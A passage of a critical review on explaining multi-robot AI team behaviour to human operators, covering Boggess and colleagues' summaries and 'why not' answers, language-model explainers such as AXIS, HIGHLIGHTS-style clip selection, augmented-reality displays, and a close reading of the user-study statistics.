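In the warehouse, all 153 conditions came out as "may". Boggess and colleagues attribute this to highly asynchronous execution, in which each robot works through its own deliveries and few shared tasks link their logs. The answer is accurate, since the logs don't show what depends on what, but an operator can do nothing with it. Size is not the only cause, because the answer for a warehouse with three separately trained robots and four tasks also had no "must" conditions and two "may" conditions. A program could recognise such cases and report in one sentence that the logs do not show what the task depends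 on.

The "what" answers in the same paper can have the opposite problem of sounding too certain. To answer "What do the robots do after task C?", the program collects the tasks that directly follow C in each diagram and presents them as the tasks that come next. As printed, the algorithm pools these tasks over all runs, so a task that followed C in only one run out of a hundred is still presented as certain. The food-gathering result fits this reading, since there were nine tasks and the answer listed all eight others as certain to come next. They can't all come next in the same run, and the answer doesn't help the operator decide which one to expect.

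### "Why not in this order?"

An operator who has seen a summary may want to know why the team does not follow some other plan. In 2023 Boggess and colleagues developed a method for answering such questions. The operator names some tasks, the robots for each and the order, and may leave out the rest of the plan.

The program first translates the question into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. For the earlier question about the obstacle and the fire, let *τ*₁ stand for "robots 1 and 2 remove the obstacle" and *τ*₂ for "robot 2 fights the fire alone". The formula is

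P>0 [ ◇ ( *τ*₁ ∧ ◇ *τ*₂ ) ]

The diamond means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". The formula means that the probability that *τ*₁ eventually happens and *τ*₂ eventually happens after it is greater than zero. A longer plan adds more steps inside the brackets.

A model checker, a program, then searches the team's policy abstraction exhaustively for a route that satisfies the formula. If it finds one, the answer is yes, the team could do this. The answer doesn't include a probability, so a plan the team follows once in ten thousand runs gets the same yes as one it follows every other run.

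Boggess and colleagues prove that a yes answer is always right, but the proof assumes that the team can follow every route on the map. The map records who has done what but not in which order, so merging situations can join the start of one run to the end of another, creating a route that no team ever took. A yes based on such a route may be wrong.

If no route fits, the map may be missing something the team rarely does, so the program runs more simulations in a process called guided rollout. It scores each state on the map by how many steps of the operator's plan the team has completed by then, and discards any route that has already broken the plan. It then restarts the policy from the states with the highest scores, beginning with those it has sampled least, and adds what happens to the map. If the model checker still finds no route, Boggess and colleagues conclude "with high probability"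 that the plan is infeasible, provided there are enough rollouts and they run for long enough.

The experiments used ten rollouts of at most 50 steps each. Even if all ten started from the right situation, there would be about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that none of them showed a course of events that follows from it one time in twenty. If the answer after ten rollouts is no, the operator can conclude that the plan is unusual, but it would take many more rollouts to show that the team never follows it.

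### Repairing the question

When the answer is no, the program explains why by correcting the operator's plan one error at a time. In Boggess and colleagues' example, the team usually has robots 2 and 3 fight the fire, then robots 1 and 2 remove the obstacle, then robots 1 and 3 rescue the victim. The operator asks about a different plan, in which robots 1 and 2 remove the obstacle, robot 1 rescues the victim alone, and robots 2 and 3 fight the fire last.

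1. The first step of the plan already fails. The program collects the states in which the team has just removed the obstacle and uses Quine-McCluskey to find what sets them apart. In all of them, robots 2 and 3 have already put out the fire. The first explanation is that the team must fight the fire before it removes the obstacle, and the program moves the fire to the front of the plan.
2. The new plan gets as far as the rescue, which fails. In the states where the team rescues the victim, robots 1 and 3 do it together. The second explanation is that robot 1 needs robot 3's help, and the program adds robot 3.
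3. The model checker finds a route that fits the corrected plan. The program stops and prints both explanations.

If a task never happened in any simulation, the program reports this, drops the task from the plan and continues. Plans have finitely many steps, so the process always ends. Boggess and colleagues call the result correct and complete because it gives a reason for every failure. Their baseline, a single-agent method they extended to teams, explains only the first failure.

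The explanations use the words "cannot" and "must", but they describe only what the trained team did in simulation. This matters to an operator who can take over the robots, because "the robots cannot do this" seems to rule out ordering them to do it, while "the robots have never done this in simulation" would leave that option open.

### Waiting for the answer

Questions about order take much longer than the others. Boggess and colleagues timed one feasible and one infeasible question in each of twelve settings, on a machine with 132 GB of memory. Feasible questions took between 0.8 and 24.4 seconds, and infeasible ones between 2.2 and 126.8. These are the smallest search-and-rescue setting and the largest setting of each kind:

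| Setting | Robots | Tasks | Feasible plan (seconds) | Infeasible plan (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Search and rescue | 5 | 5 | 24.4 | 89.8 |
| Food gathering | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 20.5 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 8 | 21.7 | 85.2 |
| Pressure plates and doors | 9 | 5 | 1.4 | 126.8 |

The paper describes these times as "within seconds", which is fair for an engineer testing a policy at a desk. In a live mission, an operator who asks why the robots don't follow another plan usually expects to hear that the plan won't work. That answer takes longest because the program has to run extra simulations and repair the plan. Going from three rescue robots to five made the wait about forty times as long. After a minute and a half, the fire may have spread to another room, and the operator may already have acted without the answer.

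Part of the wait is avoidable. The program finishes its first check before it starts the extra simulations, so it could show "not in the runs so far" at once and confirm or withdraw this later. Since the policy does not change during the mission, the program could also prepare answers beforehand. But five tasks can be done in 120 orders, and if any group of the five robots might do each task, there are more than three billion complete plans. A designer would therefore have to guess which few the operator will ask about.

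The method also checks a plan from the start of the mission, a problem that a faster computer would not fix. By the time an operator asks, the robots may have finished two tasks and lost a member, and the operator needs to know whether the plan is possible from that point. The model checker could start from the current state, but only if the program has a record of that state, which poor radio contact can prevent.

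The programs answered "when", "why not" and "what" questions so quickly that computing time hardly matters. The 2022 program needed less than four seconds at worst and the 2026 program less than one. For these questions, most of the delay comes from noticing a problem, putting the question into a form the program accepts and reading the reply.

### Language models that choose the method

Operators don't naturally speak in templates such as "Why don't [robots] do [task] in [state]?", but a language model could translate their ordinary speech into one. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *TalkToAgent* with a trained controller for a system of four connected water tanks. One language model reads the user's question and chooses among existing explanation tools, such as one that shows which measurements most influenced an action. If no tool fits, it returns an error. Another model explains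 the tool's output in words. When a question requires new code, a further model checks whether the code does what the user asked and sends it back if it does not.

With the language model GPT-4.1, the system matched 96.7% of questions to the right tool. For the rest, about one question in thirty, the user would get a possibly correct answer to a different question. A display could reduce this risk by showing the system's interpretation of the question above the answer. The test had a single controller and no time pressure, but choosing the right tool should be no harder for a team whose explainer accepts only three or four kinds of question.

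### AXIS

In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give the language model a larger role. Their system, AXIS, lets the model run counterfactual experiments in a simulator before it answers. These experiments show what would have happened if something had been different.

The user asks about one agent's action, for example why vehicle 0 changed to the left lane. AXIS converts the record of the scene into text, with positions, speeds and named manoeuvres such as "stop" or "change lane". The language model can then add a vehicle, remove one, make one behave differently from a certain moment, or look up what one was doing at a certain time. The simulator runs the changed scene, AXIS turns the result into text, and the model writes a provisional explanation. This repeats for up to ten rounds or until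 the model requests no more information. The model then writes a final answer from all the information gathered.

In the lane-change scene, vehicle 0 changed lanes after vehicle 1 cut in front of it and slowed down to turn right. With the simulator, the five language models in the test could remove vehicle 1 or force vehicle 0 to stay in its lane and see what happened, and all of them identified vehicle 1's manoeuvre as the cause. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 gave an equally readable explanation that got the cause backwards, saying that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and that "creating space" had made the lane change attractive.

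The test covered ten driving scenes with up to five vehicles. The earlier version of the paper, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), lists the 22 questions asked about these scenes. Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with an expert's description of the scene and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanation to pick the vehicle's goal and next action from four options each. No people took part in the test. The table converts the published accuracies into numbers of questions, and the first figure in each cell is for the language model without the simulator.

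| Language model | Correctness (1 to 5) | Goals right, of 22 | Next actions right, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 13 → 16 | 13 → 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 11 → 16 | 13 → 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 10 → 14 | 6 → 14 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 12 → 15 | 13 → 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 11 → 11 | 13 → 11 |

Correctness rose for all five models. The judge predicted goals more accurately with four of them, and next actions more accurately with two and less accurately with three. With no explanation, the judge got about 12 of 22 predictions of each kind right, so it did slightly worse with some AXIS explanations than with none. Most of these differences amount to a few questions and could be chance.

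The correctness scores also favour AXIS, because Gyevnár and colleagues reported, for each question, the round whose explanation the judge had rated highest, whereas the language model without the simulator had only one attempt. In use, nobody could pick the best round, because there would be no expert description to compare it with. In the averages over all rounds, which the 2025 version also gives, the simulator improved o4-mini's correctness in six scenes and lowered it in four, and the same was true of GPT-4.1. The expert description that the judge received for the first scene is also wrong, as it has the vehicle moving left when it moves to the right lane.

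AXIS did worst in the three scenes with vehicles hidden from view and the two in which a vehicle behaved irrationally. In the irrational scenes, the language models mostly ignored the odd behaviour and never simulated a vehicle breaking the rules. In the hidden-vehicle scenes, despite a warning that some vehicles might be out of sight, they either missed the hidden vehicle's role or treated every other vehicle as hidden. An operator at a disaster site is likely to ask about similar cases, such as a robot with a broken sensor or a victim behind a wall. Stronger models have since replaced all five language models tested, so current ones may do better.

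AXIS also needs a simulator that behaves like the real place, and a collapsed building won't already have one. AXIS took about five rounds on average, each with a simulation and two replies from the language model, so an answer would arrive more slowly than one from a template. Gyevnár and colleagues say they don't know how the method would scale to settings with many more agents, such as warehouses.

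### Fluent and false

When an answer from a template is wrong, a person can trace the error to a feature or a list of cooperation requirements. A language model can add a false detail that has no source and reads as smoothly as the true statements around it. In participant studies, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) observed that lay readers struggle to spot invented facts (*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*).

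To limit the problem, they tested a method on a simulated rescue team with a medic, who treats victims, and an engineer, who clears rubble. A program first imitates the agent with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. It then gives the language model only the path through the tree for the situation in question to explain. In one comparison, the agents were exploring the building before doing anything else, but the situation also fit a different strategy. The language model received either the decision path, raw records of situations and actions, or no information about the agent's behaviour, and an expert checked 20 explanations of each kind. The explanations identified the strategy correctly in 90% of cases when based on the path and in none otherwise.

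Even with the decision path, the answers were not always reliable. When the exploring agents were pursuing a long-term goal, the explanations identified the strategy in 90% of cases but the specific goal in only 25%. An operator could therefore read an answer that is right about the robot's general intention but wrong about which room it is heading for, and the wording would not show which part is wrong.

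AXIS keeps a record that could help with this. If an answer claims that vehicle 0 would have stayed in its lane without vehicle 1, the record should contain a simulation in which the language model removed vehicle 1. A program could look for that simulation, compare the claim with its outcome, and delete or mark any claim that has no such simulation. The operator would not have to check the claims and would see fewer sentences.

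## How to choose what a busy operator is shown, and when

Deleting unsupported claims shortens an answer, but an operator in the middle of a mission may have time to read only one or two of the remaining sentences, so the explainer needs a rule for what to show. Researchers have mostly developed such rules for single agents, and much of the work is about choosing a few clips for a person to watch from hours of recorded behaviour.

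### The moments with most at stake

Most of what a robot does is uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Their program looks for situations in which the choice of action makes a large difference, using the agent's *Q*-values. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the future reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its policy. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best action and the worst:

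*I*(*s*) = maxₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*)

These are invented values for a rescue robot with three possible actions:

| Situation | *Q*-values | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 10, 9, 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Door of a burning room | 10, 9.5, −30 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Junction with one good route | 10, 2, 1 | 9 | 8 |

HIGHLIGHTS would show the burning room first, although two of the three actions there are almost equally good and the clip would show only that the robot does not walk into the flames. *I Don't Think So* (2021), a paper on comparing agents, uses a later version of the rule, based on the gap between the best and second-best actions. That version would show the junction first. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the HIGHLIGHTS measure is sensitive to the number of available actions.

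HIGHLIGHTS runs 50 simulations and keeps five clips of 40 steps each. The most important moments may resemble one another, so a variant compares each new candidate with the most similar clip already chosen and can replace only that one. In an experiment, people watched clips of Pac-Man players of different skill and picked one to play on their behalf. They chose the better player significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips or clips from the start of the recordings, and the variant improved their choices further.

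However, the *Q*-values are the agent's own estimates. A robot that never met a gas leak in training may expect no loss from walking into one, so the rule would skip the moment an operator most needs to see. Viewers can also miss the point of a clip. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which uses similar videos, reports that users sometimes could not tell which part of the behaviour the video was highlighting, a serious problem when the scene changes at every step.

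### The riskiest moments

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) estimates danger separately from reward. It trains a second function, *Q*risk(*s*, *a*), to predict the total future cost of safety violations, such as hitting a wall. A situation counts as safety-critical if the predicted cost of the agent's action there exceeds a set threshold. This can reveal a danger that the agent ignores, if someone has defined it as a violation and it occurred in the recordings.

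In a user study, 270 people in nine groups answered questions about an agent steering past obstacles to a goal. They had to predict its action, give the reason for it and judge whether the agent would arrive safely. Some saw task and risk values for the riskiest moments, some saw a graph of the whole policy, and some saw a graph that included the values. When an attacker forced some of the actions of an agent with no safety mechanism, participants answered 48% of questions correctly with the riskiest moments and 60% with either graph. With a safety mechanism, they answered 69% correctly with the riskiest moments, 74% with the plain graph and 77% with the combined one.

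Showing only the riskiest moments was the least useful display, and adding risk values to the graph did not help with the unsafe agents. The values were also rough, with a normalised error of 33% to 63% depending on the agent. Operators may need an overview of the mission beside a list of dangerous moments to interpret it.

### What to show someone who may take over

An operator who can take control needs to know where the robot will do worse than a person would. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) describe a person who chooses at every step whether to take over for a fixed number of steps, with a fixed penalty for doing so. If the robot would earn 4 points from the current step onward, and a takeover would raise that to 9 with a penalty of 3, taking over gains 2 points.

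Menkes and colleagues show the person a few recorded episodes before the task starts, because explaining each situation live and expecting an immediate decision may not be feasible. They propose three ways to score a set of episodes. All three ask how much a learning program can work out about the agent from those episodes alone, as a stand-in for what a person would learn:

- **Uncertainty:** Several neural networks learn to estimate the agent's *Q*-values from the summary, and several others learn from all the recordings. The score is the average of Var(*Q*summary) / Var(*Q*all) over episodes held back for testing, where Var measures how much the networks in a group disagree. Lower is better.
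- **Value error:** The score is the average of (mean *Q*all − mean *Q*summary)², the squared gap between the two groups' average estimates. Lower is better. This guards against a summary from which the networks all learn the same wrong value.
- **Imitation:** A program learns from the summary to predict the agent's actions. The score is the average of log *P*(*a* | *s*), where *P* is the probability it gave to the action the agent actually took. Higher is better. A probability of 0.9 contributes −0.11 and one of 0.05 contributes −3.0.

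There are more than eight trillion ways to choose 5 episodes out of 1,000, so a genetic algorithm searches for a good set by combining sets that already score well.

In a pilot, participants watched a summary and then tried to pick out the same agent among others. If the summary contained a collision, they tended to choose other scenes with collisions, regardless of the agent's speed or lane changes. They also found seven episodes too long, so the main study used five.

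The main study had 160 participants and a simulated car that drove well in three lanes and badly in the leftmost one. Participants saw a summary with either a high or a low imitation score, then looked at pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. Those who saw the high-scoring summary chose better (*p* = 0.02). No group went without a summary, so the study does not show that either summary is better than none. Menkes and colleagues did not test the other two scores with this task. Because participants had to take over in one scene of each pair, the study could not detect people who take over too often, which the paper describes as half of the problem.

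The imitation score averages over all recorded situations, so common ones dominate, a weakness that Menkes and colleagues criticise in an earlier method. A car that changes lanes erratically on an empty road is easy to find in the recordings, but a driver gains little by taking over. Weighting each situation by how much a takeover would help would fit the task better.

### Starting from what the operator believes

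An example teaches an operator nothing if they already expected it. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, choose examples for each person, in a scenario where a first responder must decide which tasks to give a rescue drone. The program starts with a list of candidate policies, such as the 24 possible orders of four tasks, and estimates how strongly the person believes in each. The person answers the question "What do you think the robot will do in this scenario?" for the situations that should best separate the candidates. The program then picks the examples that should most raise the person's belief in the true policy.

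The program's estimate of the operator's belief allows for misunderstanding. Suppose an operator gives the true order a 30% chance, and the program shows an example that only the true order can explain. If the operator understood the example, that belief would rise to 100%. If the chance of understanding is 50%, the program's new estimate is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 30% = 65%. An example that fits every candidate order would leave the belief at 30%.

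Qian and colleagues tested this with 30 students, who first learned one robot policy and then had to learn a changed one after a "software update". On questions about the robot's goals and their order, the personalised group scored 86% in a navigation task and 88% in a rescue task, compared with 71% and 77% for the other group. Both groups took the quizzes, which kept the comparison fair but left out the time quizzes take, which a designer could instead use to show more examples.

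The quizzes did not always identify what people believed. In a pilot, 33 online participants each read a description of the robot's goals, and the program then tried to infer from their answers which description they had read. It identified the exact description for 12 people in the rescue task and 2 in the navigation task, although for some others it chose a nearly identical policy. Participants correctly predicted only about 9 of 12 moves in the rescue task and 6 of 12 in the navigation task. Even with an accurate description of a robot's goals, an operator may be unable to predict its next move.

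After an update, a program can also select the situation in which the old and new policies differ most. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) analysed data from 280 people who corrected an agent's behaviour and then judged whether the updated agent was better. When the update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the two policies side by side in the situation with the largest difference in score chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw them in the situation they had just corrected. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations, so satisfaction ratings would not have identified the better display.

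### The price of detail

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, make the cost of reading part of the rule. Let *X* be the full detail, *Z* the simplified version that the person sees, and *Y* what the person needs to predict. The program chooses *Z* to

maximise *I*(*Y*; *Z*) − *β* *I*(*X*; *Z*)

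Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits of information one quantity provides about another. The first term measures how much information the simplified version carries about what matters, and the second measures how much detail it keeps. The coefficient *β* sets the penalty for each bit of detail.

Suppose a building has eight rooms and the robots will search the four on the ground floor. The operator will need to know whether they will search one particular room, which is equally likely to be any of the eight. A list of all eight rooms keeps 3 bits of detail, and "ground floor only" keeps 1 bit. Both reveal the 1 bit that the operator needs. At *β* = 0.2 the list scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and "ground floor only" scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. At *β* = 1.5 both scores are negative, so it is best to show nothing, which scores 0.

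Sanneman and colleagues tested whether the two terms correspond to understanding and workload. They showed people coloured maps of the rewards on a five-by-five grid, at different levels of detail, and analysed 45 of 51 responses. In place of the first term they measured distortion, the error in predicting rewards from the map. Understanding fell as distortion rose, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.97. Workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire rose with detail when the rewards were random (correlation 0.53). When the rewards changed smoothly across the grid, the correlation was weak and not significant (0.23), perhaps because a smooth pattern is easy to take in at any level of detail.

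The participants had no time limit, so the study doesn't establish a value of *β* for an operator dealing with a fire. A designer would have to measure *β* under time pressure, and could then raise it automatically when the operator is busiest.

### Before, during and after the mission

Clips, quizzes and summary charts fit a briefing before the mission, when the operator has minutes to spare. But a briefing can only describe usual behaviour, and the operator has to remember it. An explanation given during the mission can respond to events, but it also takes some of the operator's attention away from them. A review afterwards can use the complete logs, so it suits the diagrams of single runs and the slow answers to questions about task order. However, it can improve only later missions.

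Clips show how an agent moves, but viewers have to find the patterns themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) instead turns 50 recorded episodes into text and uses a language model to describe the agent's habits. Participants preferred these descriptions to HIGHLIGHTS clips and recognised agents from them at least as well. The program writes ten versions and keeps the one ranked fifth by closeness to their average, because the closest tend to be too general and the most distant too specific. Text is also quicker to consult again than video, but it may include invented details and is poor at showing where robots are.

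### Guidance in a headset

An augmented-reality headset can display information at the location it describes. In *Descriptive and Prescriptive Visual Guidance to Improve Shared Situational Awareness* (Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes, 2022), 19 people wore one while searching a nine-by-five grid of boxes for four virtual mines. A virtual drone flew three squares for every square the person walked. Its sensor missed 1% of mines and gave a false alarm over 10% of empty squares.

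The MARS method keeps a probability for each square and updates it after every reading. It sends the drone towards squares where the probability is close to 50% and plans a route for the person. Participants saw the route as arrows, the probabilities as a heat map on the floor, or both.

The arrows don't show how uncertain the advice is. If each square starts with the average chance of a mine, 4 in 45, one alarm raises that chance to only about 49%, because most squares are empty and false alarms are common. A second independent alarm raises it to about 90%. An arrow looks the same in both cases, but the heat map shows the difference.

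| Display | Time to finish (seconds) | Time per move (seconds) | Moves that followed the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows | 253 | 8.6 | 83% |
| Heat map | 297 | 10.4 | no route shown |
| Both | 237 | 8.7 | 78% |

People finished significantly faster with the combined display than with the heat map alone, and moved significantly faster with arrows than with the heat map. The other differences in time, and the difference in how often people followed the route, were not significant. Everyone used the combined display last, after two rounds of practice, so practice may explain some of its advantage. The study had no scored round without guidance, so it can't show how much any display helped.

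Participants trusted the arrows least, and several found them frustrating when the route suddenly changed without explanation. They also tended to rate the arrows as more demanding than the heat map, contrary to what Tabrez and colleagues had expected, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Some people missed changes in the heat map outside their field of view and asked for an alert. These comments suggest giving a reason when the advice changes and otherwise staying quiet.

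### Learning what to leave out

When a person works among many robots, showing everything about all of them clutters the view. Chandan, Albertson and Zhang (2022), in *Learning Visualization Policies of Augmented Reality for Human-Robot Collaboration*, train a program called VARIL to switch parts of the display on and off. In their simulated warehouse, twelve robots bring boxes to drop stations, where a person unloads them. For each robot, VARIL can show its position, its planned path and a moving outline that indicates where it is heading. It chooses what to show based on six simple facts, including how far away the person is, how long the robot has waited and whether many displays are already on nearby.

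VARIL learned by imitation. The paper's first author watched the simulation and ticked the displays that should be on, while the program recorded the situation and the choice every four seconds. VARIL retrained after every 25 records until it had 6,000.

Twenty-five people then controlled the worker from a keyboard, once with VARIL and once with each of two displays from earlier research that always showed the same kinds of information. With VARIL, the robots waited less and the task was completed significantly faster (*p* between 0.01 and 0.05). Participants also found VARIL less distracting and the robots easier to keep track of. They did not rate the work as less mentally demanding, but that question was about the task, not the display. VARIL copies one expert's opinion of what is useful, and the study measured a worker's efficiency. VARIL might switch off a display that an operator needs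 to catch a robot's mistake.

### From one robot to a team

HIGHLIGHTS, xSRL, the takeover summaries, the personalised examples and SySLLM's written summaries were designed for one agent. MARS allows several robots, but its experiment used one drone. Only VARIL was tested with a team.

The HIGHLIGHTS formula is sensitive to the number of actions, and applying it to a team with one joint policy makes this problem worse. Three robots with five actions each have 125 joint actions, and at least one of these is likely to be disastrous in almost any situation, so nearly every moment would look important.

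If the robots have separate policies, scoring each one alone can understate the importance of moments when they must cooperate. Suppose two robots must lift an obstacle together. The team earns 10 if both lift, 2 if both wait and 0 if only one lifts, a gap of 10 between best and worst. If robot 1's values assume that its partner lifts half the time, lifting is worth 5 and waiting is worth 1, a gap of only 4. A program that ranks moments by the gap in robot 1's values could therefore show the operator something the robot does alone instead of the lift.

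Personalising summaries also becomes harder. Four tasks can be ordered in 24 ways, but if any one of three robots can do each task, there are 1,944 combinations of order and assignment. If each question has five possible answers, two perfectly chosen questions could in principle distinguish the 24 orders, but distinguishing the 1,944 combinations would take at least five. More would be needed in practice because people answer inconsistently.

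VARIL avoids this growth by choosing the displays for each robot separately. Three displays that can each be on or off give eight combinations for one robot, but almost 69 billion for twelve. The separate decisions control clutter, but none of the six facts covers whether two robots depend on each other. For teams with separate policies, Boggess has proposed an augmented-reality display called "position overlay", and warns that information from many robots can overwhelm the user.

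A rule made for teams could show the operator moments when the robots' expectations of one another conflict, even if no robot's own values mark those moments as important. The test for coordination failures already checks for such conflicts.

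## What the user studies of team explanations measured

Boggess and colleagues tested their summaries and answers in four online surveys, one each for the 2022 and 2023 papers and two for the 2026 paper. They recruited participants through university mailing lists and paid a bonus for correct answers. Every participant used both the new explanation and a baseline method for comparison, in random order. In 2022 they also randomly assigned the sets of questions to the methods, so that an easier set could not favour one method.

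| Survey | People | New explanation | Baseline | Correct with the new one | Correct with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, summaries | 116 | Chart of tasks | Animation | 1.8 of 2 (90%) | 0.9 of 2 (45%) |
| 2022, answers | 116 | Relevant features only | All features | 5.2 of 6 (87%) | 2.3 of 6 (38%) |
| 2023, order of tasks | 88 | Every fault in a plan | First fault only | 3.1 of 4 (78%) | 0.6 of 4 (15%) |
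| 2026, summaries | 20 | Table of tasks with ordering rules | One graph for each robot | 4.25 of 6 (71%) | 3.1 of 6 (52%) |
| 2026, answers | 21 | "Must" and "may" conditions | "Must" conditions only | Averages in a bar chart | Averages in a bar chart |

The new explanation did significantly better in every row, including the last (*p* ≤ 0.01). Some of the gaps are very large, and the sample questions help explain why.

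### The chart and the animation

In the 2022 study, the chart and the animation both showed the most probable course of the mission, so this comparison mostly tests the format. One question was "Which robots are required to remove obstacle B?", with seven options covering every group that could be formed from the three robots. Participants could look up the obstacle in the chart and read off the robots, but in the animation they had to catch the moment when the robots met at the obstacle and remember which ones were there. They scored half as well with the animation as with the chart, though still well above the 14% expected from guessing.

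Neither display contains enough information to establish which robots were "required". The chart shows which robots removed the obstacle in one course of events, so a participant has to assume that no other group could have done it. That assumption is correct for an obstacle that needs both ground vehicles, but wrong for the victim in the small mission, because either ground vehicle can help the drone.

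### Filtered answers and the level of guessing

The other part of the 2022 survey compared answers with and without the relevance filter. A sample "when" question shows a map and gives the rule that robot III rescues the victim when it and either robot I or robot II detect the victim. Participants had to say whether robot III rescues the victim on this map, which meant checking which robots were close enough to detect the victim and applying the rule.

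That question and the sample "why not" question each have two options, and the sample "what" question has six. If the rest of the survey followed the same pattern, a person guessing at random on all six questions would get 2 × ½ + 2 × ½ + 2 × ⅙ = 2.33 right on average. Participants given the unfiltered answers averaged 2.3, so in that case the answers were no more useful on average than having none.

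The gap between 38% and 87% is unsurprising, because an unfiltered answer can leave out the need for a second robot, or list every possible action when the question is which one is most likely. The gap is therefore good evidence that the filter is needed, but it does not show how much the filtered answers would add to any other reasonable display.

### An error in the 2022 statistics

Boggess and colleagues report using a paired *t*-test, which compares each person's two scores. With 116 people, such a test has 115 degrees of freedom, which reflect the number of independent observations. The paper reports 462 and 1,390, which match a test that counts answers instead of people and treats the two sets of answers as separate groups. If 116 people answer two questions with each of two methods, they give 464 answers, and with six questions they give 1,392. Such a test has two fewer degrees of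 freedom than answers.

One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so a test that treated each answer as coming from a different person would make the result look more certain than it is.

The effect sizes suggest a misprint instead. Dividing the printed *t* values, 15.8 and 21.1, by the square root of 115 gives 1.5 and 2.0, the effect sizes in the paper. Dividing them by the square roots of 462 and 1,390 would give 0.7 and 0.6. The same formula reproduces the effect sizes in the 2026 paper.

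The differences would be significant even if the two sets of scores had come from separate groups of 116 people. In that case, the published averages and standard deviations would give *t* values of about 13 and 16, far above the 2 or so needed for significance.

### Plans with two faults

The 2023 survey tested answers to questions about the order of tasks. Participants saw the team's usual plan (A), another plan that fails (B) and an explanation of why it fails. They then had to judge a third plan (C). The sample question adds a Plan C to the two plans from the earlier example of repairing a question (robots in brackets):

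| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the usual plan | Fire (2 and 3) | Obstacle (1 and 2) | Victim (1 and 3) |
| B, which fails | Obstacle (1 and 2) | Victim (1) | Fire (2 and 3) |
| C, to be judged | Fire (2 and 3) | Obstacle (1 and 2) | Victim (1) |

The question is whether Plan C is feasible, and the options are "yes", "no" and "not sure". The new explanation gives both faults in Plan B, which deals with the fire too late and sends robot 1 to the victim alone. Plan C deals with the fire first but still sends robot 1 alone, so the correct answer is "no".

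The baseline explanation gives only the reason about the fire. Someone who relies on it will see that Plan C corrects that fault and will answer "yes". Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that participants could not answer this question correctly without the missing reason.

This helps to explain why people scored only 15% with the baseline explanations, less than half of what they would get by guessing among three options. The explanations must have steered them towards wrong answers. Plans with several faults cannot be the whole cause, because two of the four questions in each trial were about plans with only one fault. Even if every correct answer had been on those two questions, people would have got at most 30% of them right, which is still below chance. The paper notes that the baseline could also miss a need for cooperation, which would mislead people about single faults too.

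An incomplete explanation can do harm, because an operator who learns of one fault may repair it and go ahead with a plan that still fails. The survey contains much less information about how well people use a complete explanation compared with, for example, a plain list of which robots each task needs.

### Summaries for robots with separate policies

In the 2026 survey on summaries, Boggess and colleagues showed participants the three most frequent plans from 100 runs, with a red border around the most likely one. The baseline used side-by-side graphs, in which they highlighted each robot's most likely sequence of tasks.

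Participants answered questions about whether certain robots can do a task, which robots are most likely to do it, and whether one task must always come before another. They got 71% right with the new summaries and 52% with the baseline. Boggess and colleagues attribute the difference to the baseline's separate graphs, which make cooperation hard to see.

People using the new summaries still got 29% of questions wrong. If errors were independent, an operator who used such a summary to settle three questions would get all three right only about 36% of the time. The participants also had advantages an operator would lack. They had a short tutorial just before each trial, a bonus for accuracy and nothing else to attend to.

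Some errors may come from the questions about what must "always" happen, which readers can't answer from three plans unless those plans cover nearly all the runs. In the largest search-and-rescue mission, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so three plans would cover 3% of the runs.

### Answers with "may" conditions

In the other 2026 survey, 21 people read answers to questions about a search-and-rescue mission. The sample "what" question is about what happens after robot 2 checks the stairs. According to the explanation, rescuing the victim and removing the obstacle will come next, and the fire task may. Participants then had to tick every task that *could* follow.

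The correct answer includes the fire, but the baseline lists only the tasks that are certain to follow, so its readers have no reason to tick it. The sample "why not" question also has "maybe" as an option, and a baseline without "may" conditions gives readers no reason to choose it. The survey therefore tested readers on the kind of information that the new method adds and the baseline omits.

With that advantage, the new answers did far better on all three types of question. Boggess and colleagues show the average scores only in a bar chart, but the test statistics set a minimum for the size of the gains. Each participant answered two questions of each type with each method, so if every question counted as simply right or wrong, a person's gain is a whole number. A whole number is never larger than its own square, and from this it follows that

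average gain ≥ *d*² / (1 + *d*²)

where *d* is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains. The paper reports *d* as 2.16 for "when" questions, 2.96 for "why not" and 2.69 for "what". The average gains were therefore at least 0.82, 0.90 and 0.88 of a question out of two, or 41 to 45 percentage points.

Gains this consistent among 21 people are unlikely to be due to chance, but they come from small missions, with four robots and four tasks in the "when" questions. No participant had to read an answer comparable to the warehouse one, which had 153 "may" conditions.

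Boggess mentions another user study, in which an augmented-reality display of a team's summary raised performance and satisfaction, but the abstract gives no figures.

### What participants thought of the explanations

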